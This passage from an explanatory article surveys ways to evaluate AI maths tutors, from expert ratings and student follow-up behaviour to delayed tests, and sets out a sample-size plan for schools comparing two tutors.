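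As with average ratings, different sets of responses can produce the same average preference. A result of +0.5 could mean that half of the experts slightly preferred one tutor and the rest had no preference. It could also mean that one in six strongly preferred it and the rest had no preference.

A more basic problem is that an expert playing a confused 13-year-old already knows the algebra and so can't learn it from the tutor. The expert may also be more patient than a real student. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the trial in British schools, some pupils lost patience with LearnLM's questions, which experts playing pupils might have admired. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its Gemini models, so the original model's scores don't apply directly to what schools can use now.

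Experts can also compare lesson materials. For *StudentBench*, 51 expert tutors compared AI-written plans for students preparing for the GRE. In 2,028 reviews, they judged, for example, whether a plan put the most important topics first and whether its practice problems matched the student's mistakes. The results clearly separated most of the models. Still, a good plan can lead to a poor lesson, especially if the student stops replying.

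### What students do next

A developer can also check whether students act on a reply and do so correctly. Niousha and colleagues had an AI judge assess this for each sentence of the Berkeley tutors' feedback. If three of four sentences influenced the student's next version and the student applied two of those three correctly, the feedback scored 75% for use and 67% for success.

Two people who did the same task agreed closely, with kappas of 0.89 for use and 0.80 for success. The AI judge's kappas with them ranged from 0.67 to 0.76 for use and from 0.80 to 1.00 for success. These figures are rough because the two people checked only 20 exchanges.

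Students used feedback more when it met the rubric's criteria, but for most criteria they were not much more likely to apply it correctly. The main exception was feedback that revealed the answer, which students probably copied. A developer should therefore leave out such replies when calculating success, or count only steps that the tutor hadn't shown. In the equation example, the step 3x − 6 = 12 would count if the student wrote it after the guiding question, but not if they copied it from the worked solution.

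A student's next message can also be evidence of an AI tutor's quality. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 14,637 chatbot replies to students in a university AI course. After a complete solution, students most often asked the chatbot to write something else (30%), whereas after an explanation they most often asked about a concept (41%). This doesn't prove that explanations make students more curious, since students who already want to understand a topic may be the ones who ask for explanations.

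What students do during tutoring is a more direct measure of learning than their opinion of a reply. In the quantitative part of *StudentBench*, students who got more practice questions right during tutoring also improved more on a later test, though this may be because stronger students do better at both. Behavioural data also can't show that a student learned something if they read an explanation, understood it and closed the chat without responding.

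### Tests without the tutor

The most direct measure is a test that students take alone. It can include a problem much like the one they practised, such as 4(x − 3) = 20, and one that needs the same rule in a new setting, such as 5(x + 1) = 3(x + 7). Success on the second kind, called transfer, is better evidence that the student understands the rule and isn't only repeating a procedure.

The choice of question can change how much a tutor appears to help. In the British trial, human tutoring beat written hints by 26 percentage points when pupils retried the same question, but by only 4.5 points on the next topic. Pupils who retried a question could also rule out their first wrong choice, which raised the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 33%.

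*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) used three kinds of test question to evaluate a tutor that asked students guiding questions after a mistake. On new problems similar to those they had practiced, students with this tutor scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than those who only got explanations. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the researchers had predicted no benefit, so it needs confirmation.

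The same study shows why a test needs a comparison group. On a question about something the tutoring session didn't teach, average scores rose from 15% before the session to 64% afterwards. Without a comparison group, a researcher could easily have credited the tutor with the rise.

*StudentBench* randomly assigned 2,383 students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos for an hour, with a test before and after. Half of the students took one version of the test first, and half took the other, so that a difference in difficulty wouldn't look like learning. On average, students with AI tutors improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and by about as much as those with human tutors.

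Even this large study has trouble ranking similar tutors. With about 150 conversations for each of the 13 AI tutors, two tutors would have to differ by roughly 5 points for the study to detect the difference reliably. That is almost as much as the average benefit of having an AI tutor at all.

The students in both of these studies took the final test soon after the tutoring. A test a week later is better for a school, because students will forget some of the methods they have just learned. The test should also have enough questions to be reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula works for questions as well as raters, so if one question has a reliability of 0.2, ten similar questions have a reliability of about 0.71. Test results don't show why a tutor failed, and a tutor with good results won't help students who refuse to use it.

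### Do rubric scores predict learning?

Nobody appears to have shown that students learn more from tutors with higher scores on MRBench, TutorBench or MathTutorBench. Macina and colleagues say that MathTutorBench is meant to help researchers decide which models to test with people, not to replace studies of learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research up to the end of August 2026, concludes that AI tutoring can improve learning, but that high scores for teaching quality don't by themselves show that a tutor does so. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) argues for measuring students' real performance alongside such scores.

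Lee and colleagues rated each chatbot reply from 0 to 4 by how much of the work it did for the student, then tried to predict marks in three exams that students took without AI. Earlier marks and the kinds of messages students had sent explained between 12% and 30% of the variation in exam marks. Adding the average rating explained only another one or two percentage points, and the increase wasn't statistically significant for any exam.

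This is weak evidence against rubrics in general. More than 95% of the replies gave a full explanation or solved the problem, so hardly any students had a tutor that held back. The study also measured only one quality, and the AI model that labelled the replies was correct only about 75% of the time. But the study shows that a scale can be reliable without being much use for prediction, since two people who applied it by hand agreed closely (kappa of 0.90).

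*StudentBench* includes both expert scores and learning gains for many of the same tutors. Experts preferred the lesson plans and practice problems of Anthropic's models, especially Opus. But among the strongest quarter of students in the quantitative section, four of the five highest average gains came from Gemini tutors. That group probably had only about 20 students per tutor, so this result could be due to chance. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether expert scores and learning gains are related across all students. With 12 tutors, though, a correlation would have to be at least 0.58 to be statistically significant.

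A rubric may be valid for a narrower purpose, such as identifying errors, even if its total score doesn't predict learning. For example, a school can identify 3(x − 2) = 3x − 2 as an error in a tutor's answer without using exam results.

### A plan for choosing between two tutors

A group of schools choosing between two AI maths tutors could begin by letting a few classes try both for two weeks, with buttons for reporting that an answer was confusing, looked wrong or failed to load. Teachers should read every reported answer but not judge the tutors by the number of reports, because most students won't press the buttons.

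Next, maths teachers could score 200 replies from each tutor to the same set of student mistakes, without knowing which tutor wrote them. They need only a few criteria, such as whether the maths is correct and whether the tutor gives away the answer before the student has tried. The set should include some longer conversations, so that a tutor doesn't lose marks for starting with a question. Two teachers should score each reply and discuss disagreements, or the teachers should score enough of the same replies for the schools to adjust for some marking more harshly than others. If the teachers find no mathematical errors in 200 replies, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The schools should reject a tutor that repeatedly teaches false rules, but ignore small differences in total score.

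If both tutors pass, the schools can randomly assign students to one or the other and give everyone the same test a week after they finish the topic, without AI. The number of students needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. For a difference of 0.2, the trial needs 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392 students per group.

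Assigning whole classes to each tutor is easier to organise but requires many more students, because classmates share a teacher and often have similar marks. The required number of students increases by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in marks that lies between classes. With 25 students per class and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so each group needs about 1,333 students, or 54 classes. Randomly assigning students within each class avoids this increase, but students may show each other their tutors' answers, which would reduce the measured difference between the tutors.

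Adjusting for students' earlier marks can make the trial smaller. If those marks correlate at 0.7 with the final test, each group needs about 200 students instead of 392. Students could also use one tutor for one topic and the other for the next, with half taking the tutors in the opposite order. If students' scores on the two tests correlate at 0.5, this design needs only about 196 students in total. It works less well if what students learn from one tutor helps them with the next topic.

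A trial's results should include everyone assigned to a tutor, even those who never open it. Otherwise, a tutor that only keen students use will look better than it is. But including everyone makes a benefit harder to detect when many students don't use the tutor. If only half use it, a difference of 0.2 among users becomes 0.1 overall, and the trial needs four times as many students to detect it.

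If the schools also want to know whether either tutor is better than ordinary practice, they need a third group that uses neither. They should decide in advance what they will do if the result is unclear. With 392 students per group, the margin of error is about 0.14 standard deviations, so if the measured difference were 0.03, either tutor could be slightly better. The schools could then reasonably choose based on price, privacy or teachers' preferences.

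### Better questions for students

The schools can use the same trial to check whether another question, such as "Could you now solve a similar problem alone?", works better than "How helpful was this answer?" It prompts students to think about next week's test instead of tonight's homework. Showing an actual problem, such as 4(x − 3) = 20, would be better still, since students may disagree about what counts as similar.

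To check the question, the schools should ask it straight after the tutoring and put a problem of the same kind in the test. Suppose 200 students answer, with these invented results:

| Answer | Students | Solved the problem a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 150 | 90 (60%) |
| No | 50 | 15 (30%) |

Students who said they could solve the problem were twice as likely to solve it as students who said they couldn't. But students were too optimistic overall, since 75% said they could solve it and only 52.5% did. A teacher could use the answers to decide whom to help first, but not to estimate how many students had learned the rule.

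Some of the difference between 60% and 30% may reflect good students' greater confidence. The schools should therefore check whether the answers still predict success among students with similar earlier marks. They should also ask the ordinary helpfulness question, with the two questions in random order, and see which better predicts test results.

A question that works well for individual students can still favour the wrong tutor. If one tutor praises everything, more of its students may say yes without being more likely to solve the problem. The schools should compare students' confidence with their success separately for each tutor, and repeat the check when a developer changes the model.
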